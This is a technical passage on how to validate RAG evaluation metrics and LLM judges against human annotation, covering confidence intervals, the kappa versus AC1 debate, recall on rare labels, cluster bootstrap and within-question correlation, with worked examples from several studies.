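The precision of a result can't be judged from the sampling percentage alone, since a tenth of 500 entries is 50 and a tenth of 2,000 is 200. Dong and colleagues describe MS MARCO as having 100,000 questions. A tenth of those would be 10,000 entries, or 40,000 ratings per annotator across four dimensions, so the researchers probably worked with a much smaller selection of questions.

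The usual way to put a range around a Pearson correlation is the Fisher interval, after the statistician Ronald Fisher. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so chance can push a high coefficient further down than up, and a symmetrical margin of error would be wrong. Fisher's method first stretches the scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the new scale chance errors are roughly symmetrical, and their standard error depends only on the number of items, n:

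standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)

The analyst takes z plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, then converts both ends back to correlations with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1). For r = 0.60, z is 0.693. With 50 items, the standard error is 1/√47 = 0.146, so the interval is 0.407 to 0.979 for z and 0.39 to 0.75 for the correlation.

| Entries in the collection | A random tenth | 95% interval around r = 0.60 |
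|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.56 to 0.64 |

The first sample is consistent with a nearly useless metric and the last is not, even though all five are the same share of their collections. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) reported intervals for correlations from 96 items and called the intervals' width substantial.

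The share of items annotated matters slightly if the aim is to describe only that collection, not future questions. Annotating a tenth of the collection multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − 0.10) = 0.95, so the interval is only about 5% narrower than if the same number of items made up a thousandth of a larger collection.

Fisher's formula assumes that items are independent and scores are roughly bell-shaped. But faithfulness scores often cluster at 1, and several answers about the same document may share an error. A bootstrap works better with unusual distributions. A program draws n items with replacement from the annotated ones and recalculates the coefficient. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. To account for shared errors, it can resample whole documents instead of single answers.

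The counts take little space to report. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) lists them for each task that a second annotator repeated without seeing the first labels: 1,280 passage-statement pairs for retrieval, 416 pairs for evidence selection, 972 statements for factuality and 328 pairs for completeness. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the repeated labels, with intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples.

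### What a random draw guarantees

In simple random sampling, every possible set of n entries has the same chance of selection, so nobody can favour short answers or interesting mistakes, even unintentionally. Averaged over many draws, the sample's mean score and share of failures equal those of the whole collection. The analyst can also calculate how far a single sample is likely to differ from the collection, which is impossible for a sample picked by hand.

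But a random draw from a benchmark represents only that benchmark, and questions from Bing may differ a good deal from those a company's customers ask. Random sampling is also representative only on average, so a particular sample of 50 may by chance contain too many easy questions.

The larger problem for validating a metric is that a random sample contains few failures when failures are rare. If 2% of a system's answers are unfaithful, a sample of 50 contains one on average and has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of containing none. In that case, the annotators would spend all their time on faithful answers, which any lenient metric gets right. The researchers would need to annotate 1,500 answers to get an average of 30 unfaithful ones.

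With so few failures, the metric's detection rate can't be estimated precisely. If a sample has five unfaithful answers and the metric flags all five, the exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.48 to 1. Stratified sampling, which oversamples likely failures and corrects for this in the analysis, gives a more precise estimate from the same number of annotations.

A shortage of failures also distorts the agreement figures. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated 100 question-answer pairs from a RAG system in production. Their mean faithfulness rating was 4.78 out of 5. Ratings this uniform can bring Krippendorff's alpha close to 0, just as they lower kappa. The annotators' average ratings still had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with those of the judge model, Qwen3-32B, so they contained some information.

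### Fifty answers with fuller reporting

The faithfulness study by Levy and colleagues, published a year after the Munich one, was small, but its reporting is much more useful. Of the 50 answers, 17 came from SQuAD v2, which tests reading comprehension, 18 from MuSiQue and 15 from HotpotQA. The last two datasets require facts from several passages. The two specialists worked without seeing each other's scores or those of Ragas. Levy and colleagues print the scoring instructions in full.

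The study doesn't report confidence intervals, but they can be calculated from the number of answers. By Fisher's formula, the correlation of 0.96 between the specialists has a 95% interval of 0.92 to 0.97. The correlations between Ragas and the specialists, 0.83 and 0.77, have intervals of 0.72 to 0.90 and 0.63 to 0.86. Even with 50 answers, the specialists clearly agreed with each other better than Ragas agreed with either. Their own disagreement can't explain the gap, because a perfect metric could still reach a correlation of about 0.98.

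The same goes for the average scores. The means, standard deviations and correlations in the paper imply that Ragas scored 0.06 higher than the second specialist, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.11. It scored 0.02 higher than the first specialist, with a 95% interval of −0.02 to 0.06, which is compatible with no bias.

Readers can work out from the kappa figures how many poor answers the sample contained. Levy and colleagues split the scores into two classes at 0.5 and report a kappa of 0.929 between the specialists. With 50 answers, that figure is possible only if one specialist put 8 answers below the cut, the other put 9 there, and they differed on a single answer. Raw agreement is then 49/50 = 0.98 and chance agreement is (8 × 9 + 42 × 41) / 2,500 = 0.718, which gives a kappa of 0.929. The kappa of 0.922 between the first specialist and Ragas is possible only if Ragas scored 7 of that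 specialist's 8 low answers below the cut and no others.

The exact 95% interval for the detection rate of 7 out of 8 runs from 0.47 to almost 1, so a developer who wants Ragas to catch unfaithful answers cannot tell from this study whether it would miss half of them or hardly any. The high kappa does not reflect this uncertainty, because most of the agreement it measures is on good answers.

Kendall's τ-b shows weaker agreement than Pearson's r. It was 0.67 between the specialists, but only 0.46 and 0.40 between each of them and Ragas. If the scores had followed a bell curve, a Pearson correlation of 0.83 would correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.62. The Ragas values are probably lower than that because a few very low scores, on which everyone agrees, can produce a high r by themselves. Kendall's coefficient gives equal weight to every pair of answers, and most pairs here consist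 of two fairly good ones. Ragas with GPT-5.1 seems to separate bad answers from good ones much better than it ranks the good ones.

Results for the separate datasets would be even less precise. A correlation of 0.83 on the 17 SQuAD answers alone would have a confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.94, so the study could easily miss a real difference in correlation between simple reading questions and those that combine several passages.

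Levy and colleagues warn that their sample of 50 answers is far too small to check how Ragas ranked 122 configurations of a RAG system, since it averages only 0.4 answers per configuration. They also give the standard error of a correlation from 50 items as about 0.14. That is right for correlations near 0, but at 0.83 the standard error is closer to 0.04, so the main obstacle is the small number of answers per configuration.

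They then tried other judge models, and the results are hard to reconcile with the human study. On 220 answers, the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 correlated with those of GPT-5.1 at only 0.44, with a kappa of 0.35. The Fisher interval for that correlation, 0.33 to 0.54, is well below the interval for Ragas's correlation with either specialist. The 220 answers may have been harder or more uniform than the 50 the specialists saw, GPT-5.1 may have been less accurate on them, or Claude Opus 4.7 may have applied the instructions differently. Without human labels for the 220 answers, it is impossible to tell which judge was more accurate.

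## Agreement when almost every label is the same in the ragR study

Two people checking a good RAG system's answers will mark nearly every statement as supported, so they can agree on 95% of the statements without agreeing on a single error. Rehman and colleagues faced this problem in 2026 when they compared ragR, their R version of four Ragas metrics, with two annotators. For the faithfulness labels on one document, Gwet's AC1 between the metric and the annotators was 0.926, while Cohen's kappa was −0.010.

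### Three documents and a written protocol

The documents were an anatomy textbook for students, a UNESCO policy brief on social media in learning, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The researchers wrote 30 questions and reference answers for each document, and the retriever returned five passages per question. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged the answers. The annotators labelled the 450 passages, 383 answer statements, 90 whole answers and 130 statements from the reference answers. The reference-answer labels were for context recall, the share of a reference answer's statements that the retrieved passages support.

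When its rules on paraphrase, inference and compound statements didn't settle a borderline case, the protocol told annotators to follow the most literal evidence on the page and not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. A passage counted as useful if it supported any substantive part of the reference answer, whatever its rank. An answer got 0.5 for relevance if it covered only part of the question, was noticeably indirect or contained a lot of irrelevant material. If an item was still doubtful, the annotator had to choose a label but could explain it in a notes field.

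The metric's relevancy score is continuous, so the researchers converted it to the annotators' scale. Scores below 0.25 became 0, scores above 0.75 became 1, and the rest became 0.5. They fixed these limits before comparing the scores with the human ratings, so they couldn't pick limits that favoured the metric.

The study excluded questions that the documents could not answer. This kept out refusals, which faithfulness can't score, but it also kept out the answers that a generator sometimes invents when it should refuse. Invented answers are a likely source of unsupported statements, so excluding them helps to explain why so few statements in the study were unsupported. Rehman and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe systems that mostly worked as intended.

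### Agreement by metric

The metric-human figures are averages of the metric's agreement with each annotator. For response relevancy, kappa is linearly weighted and AC2 replaces AC1.

| Metric and document | Units | Raw: annotators | Raw: metric-human | Kappa: annotators | Kappa: metric-human | AC1: annotators | AC1: metric-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context precision, anatomy | 150 | 0.967 | 0.837 | 0.926 | 0.664 | 0.939 | 0.686 |
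| Context precision, policy | 150 | 0.973 | 0.807 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.955 | 0.640 |
| Context precision, Alice | 150 | 0.953 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.724 | 0.918 | 0.777 |
| Context recall, anatomy | 62 | 0.984 | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.350 | 0.981 | 0.938 |
| Context recall, policy | 38 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.655 | 0.827 | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| Context recall, Alice | 30 | 0.967 | 0.817 | 0.000 | −0.029 | 0.966 | 0.780 |
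| Faithfulness, anatomy | 131 | 0.954 | 0.901 | 0.604 | 0.257 | 0.948 | 0.885 |
| Faithfulness, policy | 175 | 0.954 | 0.931 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.948 | 0.926 |
| Faithfulness, Alice | 77 | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.749 | 0.303 | 0.954 | 0.887 |
| Response relevancy, anatomy | 30 | 1.000 | 0.900 | undefined | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Response relevancy, policy | 30 | 1.000 | 0.800 | undefined | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.862 |
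| Response relevancy, Alice | 30 | 0.967 | 0.817 | 0.792 | −0.066 | 0.982 | 0.854 |

Some of the kappas carry no information because at least one annotator gave every item the same label. On the anatomy and policy documents, both annotators gave every answer the top rating for relevance. The kappa between them is therefore undefined, and the kappa between either of them and the metric is 0 however many ratings match. The annotators' kappa for context recall on Alice is 0.000 because one of them marked every statement as supported.

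For context precision, both labels were common, and kappa and AC1 both indicate that the metric agreed with the annotators clearly less well than the annotators agreed with each other. For faithfulness, the two coefficients conflict. On the policy brief, faithfulness looks much more reliable than context precision by AC1 (0.926 against 0.640) but far less reliable by kappa (−0.010 against 0.594).

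### How AC1 and AC2 estimate chance

AC1 has the same form as kappa, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), but a different estimate of chance agreement:

p_e = Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (q − 1)

Here q is the number of labels and π_k is the share of units with label k, averaged over the two raters. With two labels this simplifies to 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of either label.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derived this from a model in which each rater labels most units with certainty and correctly, and guesses the rest by flipping a fair coin. Chance agreement happens only when at least one rater guesses, and then the two labels match half the time. So p_e is half the probability that at least one rater guesses. That probability can't be observed, but coin flips would push the labels towards an even split. Gwet therefore estimates it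 as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 for an even split and approaches 0 as the labels become nearly all the same. The estimate of p_e is half of that, 2π(1 − π).

Kappa is based on the assumption that any label might match by chance. If both raters mark 95% of statements as supported, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 for kappa and 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 for AC1.

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered labels, here with the same partial credit as linearly weighted kappa. Weighted agreement replaces p_o, and the chance term becomes

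p_e = (sum of all weights) × Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (q(q − 1))

In the relevance ratings for Alice, for example, the published figures imply that both annotators gave the same answer a 0 and one of them gave a second answer 0.5. Weighted agreement is 29.5/30 = 0.983. The nine weights for pairs of labels add up to 5, and Σ π_k(1 − π_k) is 0.096, so p_e is 5 × 0.096 / 6 = 0.080. AC2 is therefore (0.983 − 0.080) / (1 − 0.080) = 0.982.

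The same figures imply that the metric gave full marks to the answer both annotators had rated 0 and lower marks to four answers both considered fully relevant. AC2 between the metric and the annotators was still 0.854, while weighted kappa was −0.066.

### Is a high AC1 good news?

In Gwet's example, two raters classify 125 people. They agree that 118 have a trait and disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the low kappa hard to justify. He also ran simulations in which 95% of people had the trait and each rater guessed 5% of the time. Kappa was 32% to 39% too low on average, and AC1 was off by less than 1%.

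Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that the simulations measure bias against a "true" value taken from the guessing model itself. They also point out that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same label frequencies *disagree*. So for a fixed raw agreement, AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided, even though chance agreement also becomes more likely. In their example, two raters each mark 90% of units positive and agree as rarely as those rates allow, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

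The guessing model fits judge models poorly. A lenient judge model that marks nearly everything as supported isn't guessing at random, and its errors all go in one direction. Gwet's formula gives a low estimate of guessing when labels are this one-sided.

AC1 and AC2 are nevertheless common in work on judge models. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure because kappa falls sharply when few documents are relevant, and a study of legal RAG, *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), defends AC2 for similar reasons. But the few relevant documents are the ones a search is supposed to find. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for validation sets that are lopsided by design. In one of them, annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 preferences. Omitting kappa is easier to defend there because the aim was to show consensus,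 not to find exceptions.

Suppose a person and a metric each flag 5 of 100 statements as unsupported. The table shows what happens as more of their flags overlap.

| Flags in common | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of the person's flags that the metric found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

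In the first row, raw agreement is 0.90 because the two disagree about ten statements. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. The metric found none of the unsupported statements, so this is the lowest AC1 possible when each flags five statements. Labels assigned at random at the same rates would give an AC1 of about 0.90.

The verbal grades that many studies attach to kappa, from "slight" to "almost perfect", are therefore misleading when applied to AC1. Vach and Gerke reject this practice, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

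### Recall on the rare label

Rehman and colleagues call the metric's agreement with the annotators on faithfulness very strong, based on raw agreement and AC1. They attribute the low kappas to the lopsided labels, which make kappa depend on a handful of statements. The low kappas could also mean that the metric misses the cases that matter. The researchers' own observation that the metric and the annotators seldom flagged the same statements gives this explanation some support.

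Recall on the rare label helps to decide between these readings:

recall on unsupported statements = unsupported statements the metric flags / all statements the annotators call unsupported

The paper doesn't print the counts, but they can be worked out from its agreement figures.

| Document | Statements | Flagged by each annotator | Flagged by both | Flagged by the metric | Flagged by both and found by the metric |
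|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 131 | 5 and 11 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Policy | 175 | 7 and 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice | 77 | 5 and 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

In the policy brief, the metric flagged one statement, which neither annotator had flagged. Across the three documents, the metric found 4 of the 17 statements that both annotators considered unsupported, a recall of 0.24. The exact 95% interval, treating the statements as independent, is 0.07 to 0.50.

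Rehman and colleagues are right that kappa is unstable here. If the metric's one flag on the policy brief had been on a statement that both annotators flagged, its average kappa would have risen from −0.01 to 0.18. But lopsided labels don't force kappa to zero, since the annotators reached 0.615 with each other on the same 175 statements. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the metric was poor at detecting unsupported statements. A rule that marked every statement as supported would have had higher raw agreement on all three documents (0.94, 0.94 and 0.92, against the metric's 0.90, 0.93 and 0.90), and its AC1 would also have been higher.

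Recall is not enough on its own, because a metric that flags everything has a recall of 1. Precision on the rare label is the share of the metric's flags that are correct. At least one annotator agreed with six of the metric's 17 flags. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the recall on each of the two labels when choosing a judge model. A rule that always gives the same label has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however uneven the labels are. On the policy brief, the metric's balanced accuracy was also 0.50 against either annotator.

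*Balanced Accuracy* argues that correcting for chance is pointless when the right labels are known. In the ragR study they were not fully known, because one annotator flagged more than twice as many policy statements as the other. The analyst can calculate recall against each annotator and use the other annotator as a baseline. Of the 15 statements that the stricter annotator flagged, the other annotator flagged seven and the metric flagged none.

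The low recall estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 17 statements. Annotating more statements with the rare label would narrow the interval. The metric may still be useful for averages. On the policy brief, its mean faithfulness score was 0.983 and the annotators' was 0.952, so it correctly showed that the system was mostly faithful.

The metric was sometimes stricter than the annotators. For context recall on Alice, it marked 5 of the 30 reference statements as unsupported. One annotator flagged none of the 30, and the other flagged one, which was not among the metric's five.

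### Ratings close to the top of the scale

Numerical ratings can be just as lopsided. *The Coverage Illusion* reports a mean faithfulness rating of 4.78 out of 5 for the Danish National Encyclopedia's production system. Krippendorff's alpha among the three annotators was only 0.01 for faithfulness, compared with 0.50 for answer relevance and 0.60 for retrieval quality, where the mean ratings were lower, at 4.18 and 4.21.

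The paper attributes the alpha of 0.01 to the ceiling of the scale and adds, not quite correctly, that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near 0 if nearly all ratings were the same. If three annotators all gave 99 answers a 5 and the remaining answer a 4, the observed disagreement would be zero and alpha would be 1. If every rating were a 5, alpha would be undefined. An alpha of 0.01 means that ratings of the same answer differed about as much as ratings of different answers. The ceiling makes this more likely because it makes small differences of opinion large compared with the real differences between answers.

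The annotators' average ratings correlate with the judge model's at 0.59, which is surprisingly high given an alpha of 0.01. If the disagreement among annotators were pure noise, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of about 0.03, and even a perfect metric should correlate with that average at only about √0.03 = 0.17.

One possible explanation is that the annotators differed in strictness. Suppose one annotator rates five answers 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, and another rates them 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. They agree on which answer is worst, and their ratings have a correlation of 1. But alpha counts the constant one-point gap as disagreement, so it is −0.10. Averaging does no harm in this case, because each answer's mean includes the same strict and lenient annotators. Publishing each annotator's mean rating next to alpha would show whether this had happened.

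The correlation doesn't show that the judge model can find unfaithful answers, either. Because so many ratings are at or near 5, the correlation depends on a few lower ones. A developer would learn more by counting the answers that the annotators rated 3 or below and checking how many of those the judge model also rated 3 or below.

### Resampling whole questions

The usual confidence intervals for agreement assume that the labels are independent, but the 175 policy statements came from only 30 answers. All the statements in an answer depend on the same five passages, so if the retriever misses the right one, several statements may be unsupported. If the judge model misreads a passage, it may mislabel every statement that depends on it. Neighbouring retrieved passages in ragR also share up to 480 of their 1,600 characters, so two of them may be useful because of the same sentence.

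In Rehman and colleagues' results, the root mean squared error of the question scores was at least 1.8 times the mean absolute error for all twelve combinations of metric and document, so a few questions probably account for much of the disagreement.

A standard approximation shows how much information clustering costs:

effective number of units = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of units, m is the average number per question, and ρ is the correlation between units from the same question. With 175 statements, 5.8 per answer and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the effective number of statements is about 71.

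A cluster bootstrap gives an interval that allows for this. It works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that each resample draws 30 whole questions, with replacement, from the 30 in the study. All of a question's statements are included each time it is drawn.

Resampling whole questions keeps related errors together, so the results vary as much as they would with new questions. Suppose the answers to 20 questions contain five statements each, and a metric and an annotator disagree on every statement in two of the answers. The raw agreement is 0.90. Resampling single statements gives an interval of about 0.84 to 0.95, while resampling whole questions gives 0.75 to 1.00.

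*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) applies the method outside RAG. Its judge model had a kappa of 0.82 with the combined labels of five experts on whether submissions were valid. The researchers calculated the interval for kappa by resampling the 135 submissions.

The bootstrap doesn't work when the metric has found none of the rare cases. On the policy brief, recall would be 0 in every resample that contained an unsupported statement, so the interval would run from 0 to 0. An exact interval for 0 out of 7 runs from 0 to 0.41, but it treats the seven statements as independent. If they came from only three answers, and the statements in each answer were always right or wrong together, the result would count as 0 out of 3 and the upper limit would be 0.71.

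Resampling questions also doesn't account for the choice of documents. The metric's kappa for faithfulness ranged from −0.01 on the policy brief to 0.30 on Alice, and three documents are too few to predict its value on a fourth.

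## Correlation measured on a single system in the Orange study

A study of a single RAG system has only one answer to each question, so it can't separate the quality of an answer from the difficulty of the question. A metric's scores may correlate with human scores simply because both are low on hard questions. Brabant, who published such a study at the French telecommunications company Orange in July 2026, raises this objection to his own results.

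### Ninety-six questions about a telecoms business

Orange was developing a system to answer questions in French from 479 business documents about its offers and customer relations. The retriever combined embeddings with keyword matching, and GPT-3.5 wrote each answer from the top five passages.

Employees wrote the test questions. Each received pages of at most 1,000 words in random order and could write up to five questions per page, with a reference answer to each question and the passages that contained it. Fifteen questions have no answer in the documents, so the system should reply that it doesn't know.

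Two employees with expertise in language processing then scored all 96 answers on one scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Correct and relevant, with the right amount of detail |
| 4 | Correct, but lacks useful information or includes too much unimportant information |
| 3 | Partly correct with small errors, or "I don't know" when the reference answer has the information |
| 2 | Factually wrong |
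| 1 | Off topic |

The metrics had to match the average of two human annotators' scores. The two annotators' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, which Brabant also takes as an estimate of the best result a metric could achieve. One annotator had helped to write the dataset, so they may have judged some answers against references they wrote themselves.

### How the metrics did

Brabant's *Évaluation de métriques de RAG dans un contexte applicatif*, the French original of the paper, charts 20 metrics for answers and 11 for retrieval. All but a few older text-comparison metrics, such as BLEU, come from the Ragas, RAGChecker, DeepEval and Opik libraries. The charts show each correlation as a point with an interval, and the text gives numbers for only a few. The table adds 95% intervals calculated with Fisher's formula for 96 questions.

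| Scores compared | Pearson's r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator and the other | 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| RAGChecker claim recall and the evaluators | about 0.7 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| DeepEval contextual precision and word-level recall | above 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.64 (for r = 0.5) |
| Word-level recall and the evaluators | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.51 |
| Document-level recall and the evaluators | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |

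Orange's *Evaluation of RAG Metrics in an Application Context* links to the raw scores and the analysis code, so readers can calculate the other values. But the paper doesn't name the judge model used to compute the metrics, so the results can't be attributed to a particular judge.

Among the metrics for whole answers, RAGChecker's precision, recall and F1 correlated very strongly with the evaluators' scores, recall most of all. METEOR, an old machine-translation metric that matches the words of an answer with those of the reference, did surprisingly well. METEOR weights recall much more heavily than precision, and RAGChecker's recall also did best, so the evaluators' scores may have depended largely on whether the answers contained the expected information.

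The four faithfulness and hallucination metrics, from DeepEval, Ragas and Opik, correlated only weakly with the scores. Brabant expected this because these metrics don't use the reference answer, and a faithful answer can still be wrong. Opik's moderation metric, which checks for harmful content, didn't correlate with the scores at all, as one would hope.

For retrieval, Brabant's main measure was word-level recall, the share of words in the marked passages that also appear, at the same place in the same document, in the top five retrieved passages. Document-level recall only requires a passage from the right document, but these documents average 1,112 words, so that passage may not be the right one. DeepEval's contextual precision tracked word-level recall fairly well and needs no marked passages. The Ragas metrics that work without a language model did very badly. They count the character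 edits needed to turn one passage into another, which makes little sense when some marked passages are a single word long.

### A metric that measures only difficulty

Brabant describes a hypothetical metric that measures how easy a question is and ignores the answer. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the metric would correlate with human scores. But it couldn't be used to compare systems, because it would give every system the same score.

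*SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024) contains something close to this metric. University lecturers graded seven language models' answers to computer science exams, and the paper also collected the average student grade for most of the questions. The student averages contain no information about the models' answers, yet they correlated with the models' grades at between 0.4 and 0.6. In a study of any one of those models, the student average would have looked like a moderately good metric.

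RAGChecker's claim recall, the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, is meant to measure retrieval. In the Orange study, its correlation with the evaluators' scores was about twice that of word-level recall. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone could produce such a high correlation. He suggests that claim recall also reflects how easy the question is, or how easily a generator can extract the answer from the passages.

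Part of the gap may also arise because the annotators marked passages only on the page in front of them, when another document may contain the same information. Word-level recall gives no credit for retrieving that other document, while claim recall does. So the 0.35 may understate how much retrieval matters, and some of the 0.7 may be genuine, but data from one system isn't enough to confirm either.

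Claim recall doesn't use the generated answer, so two systems with the same retriever and different generators would get identical scores, even if one answered every question correctly and the other got them all wrong.

### Two systems and four questions

A high correlation can be badly misleading, as this invented example shows. People score the answers of systems A and B from 1 to 5, and a metric scores them from 0 to 1. The first two questions are easy and the last two are hard.

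| Question | People: A | People: B | Metric: A | Metric: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The metric gives high scores on easy questions and low ones on hard questions, and always puts A slightly ahead. People prefer A on questions 1 and 3 and B on questions 2 and 4, so within a question the metric is right exactly half the time. The result of a validation study would depend on the calculation:

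| Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| System A alone, or system B alone | 0.85 |
| All eight answers pooled | 0.79 |
| Within each question, then averaged | 0 |
| Averages of the two systems | −1 |

A team that tested the metric on either system alone would find an excellent correlation, but would pick the worse system if it used the metric to choose between A and B.

### Correlation within each question

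Brabant recommends including at least two systems. The scores then form a grid with a row for each system and a column for each question, and the analyst has to decide which of them to compare. One option is to calculate a correlation across the systems for each question and average the results:

within-question correlation = (1/M) × Σ r_j

Here M is the number of questions, and r_j is the correlation across systems between the metric's scores and the annotators' scores for answers to question j. A question's difficulty cancels out, as in a paired comparison, so a metric that measures only difficulty gets no credit.

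Machine translation provides the clearest evidence that this matters. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict a translation's quality from the source sentence alone. They then ranked it alongside the metrics in a 2023 competition on Chinese-to-English translation. It came fourth when they pooled all translations, and third when they calculated a correlation for each system separately and averaged them, which is the Orange design repeated over several systems. It came joint last when they calculated correlations within each source sentence.

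*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports a similar result for English-to-German data from 2024. A metric that used only the source text had a pooled correlation of 0.262, higher than BLEU's 0.149, but its within-sentence correlation was 0.000.

The problem may be smaller for judge models. Perrella and colleagues attribute it to training, since a metric trained on human scores can learn which sentences are usually translated badly. They think a metric that only prompts a language model is less likely to do this. But claim recall can reflect difficulty even without training, because it is calculated from the reference answer and the retrieved passages.

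The translation results also cast doubt on Brabant's claim that a single-system study can still rule out metrics. He argues that a metric with a poor correlation does not measure the criterion, which is reasonable for Opik's moderation metric. But in the 2023 competition, GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4, came ninth when Perrella and colleagues averaged the correlations computed within each system, and joint first when correlations were computed across translations of the same source sentence. A metric can be good at comparing answers to the same question even if its scores vary from question to question for irrelevant reasons, so ruling it out after a test on one system could mean discarding the best candidate.

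With two systems, the within-question correlation can only be 1 or −1, or undefined if there is a tie, so its average across questions contains the same information as pairwise accuracy. Even with a dozen systems, a tiny difference can count too much. If all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with a trivial error, that error determines the whole correlation.

Dilanni and Deutsch therefore propose correlating differences. For every pair of answers to the same question, the analyst subtracts one human score from the other and does the same with the metric's scores, then calculates a single Pearson correlation over all the pairs. Each pair counts in both directions, so the order of the systems doesn't matter. In the invented example, the human differences (A minus B) are 1, −2, 1 and −2, and the metric's are all 0.1. The correlation is −0.32 because the metric scored A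 higher each time, while people preferred B by more than they preferred A. However, one extreme score can distort the result.

### System averages and normalised scores

A developer who only wants to know which system is better can average each system's scores over all questions and correlate the averages:

system-average correlation = r(the metric's average for each system, people's average for each system)

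Every system answers the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cancel out here too, but the sample size is now the number of systems. With two systems, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. With the eight systems of the RAGChecker study, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.98.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, found that the uncertainty was large even with more systems. For the word-overlap metric ROUGE-2, tested on 16 summarisation systems and 100 articles, the confidence interval for Kendall's τ between system averages ran from −0.09 to 0.84. At the lower end, the metric would rank more than half of system pairs wrongly.

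They also tested ways to calculate such intervals. When they resampled only the articles, the 95% interval for the correlation between system averages contained the correlation found on new systems and articles in 58% to 70% of trials. Resampling both systems and articles raised this to between 82% and 98%. A bootstrap over questions alone therefore gives too narrow an interval if the metric will later score new systems.

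Brabant cites this work and Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, as evidence that within-question correlation is better than system averages at telling metrics apart. That is right, but in Gao and colleagues' tests, pooling did better still. They applied 32 metrics to data from translation, summarisation and three other tasks, split the inputs at random into halves, and checked whether both halves ranked the metrics alike. With Pearson's r, the agreement between the two rankings was:

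| How the scores were grouped | Kendall's τ between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| All outputs pooled | 0.774 |
| Within each input, then averaged | 0.768 |
| System averages | 0.698 |
| Within each system, then averaged | 0.653 |

This test measures stability, so it can't detect a bias that appears in both halves of the data, such as giving a metric credit for measuring difficulty. The tiny advantage of pooling doesn't justify accepting that bias, which the source-only translation metrics revealed. The last row is the Orange design averaged over several systems, and it was the least stable of the four.

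The remaining option is to normalise the scores by question, but only some methods of normalising remove the effect of difficulty. Brabant describes the exam study as an example and likens it to within-question correlation, although Dinh and colleagues divided each grade by the maximum number of points for the question. This puts a 5-point question and a 20-point question on the same scale, but a hard question still has lower grades than an easy one. In the invented example, dividing every human score by 5 would leave the pooled correlation at 0.79. To remove difficulty, the analyst has to subtract the question's average over all systems from each score, separately for the human and metric scores. This would give −0.32, the same as correlating the differences. Dinh and colleagues' best judge had a correlation of 0.948 with the lecturers, and some of that may be due to difficulty.

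Adding a second system needn't require more scoring. Orange's evaluators each scored 96 answers, and could instead have scored two systems' answers to 48 questions. This would have covered fewer questions but shown whether a metric could distinguish a better answer from a worse one. The two systems should resemble those the metric will be used to compare. If the developer will next choose between two generators, testing the metric on two retrievers won't help much.

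### One scale for correctness and relevance

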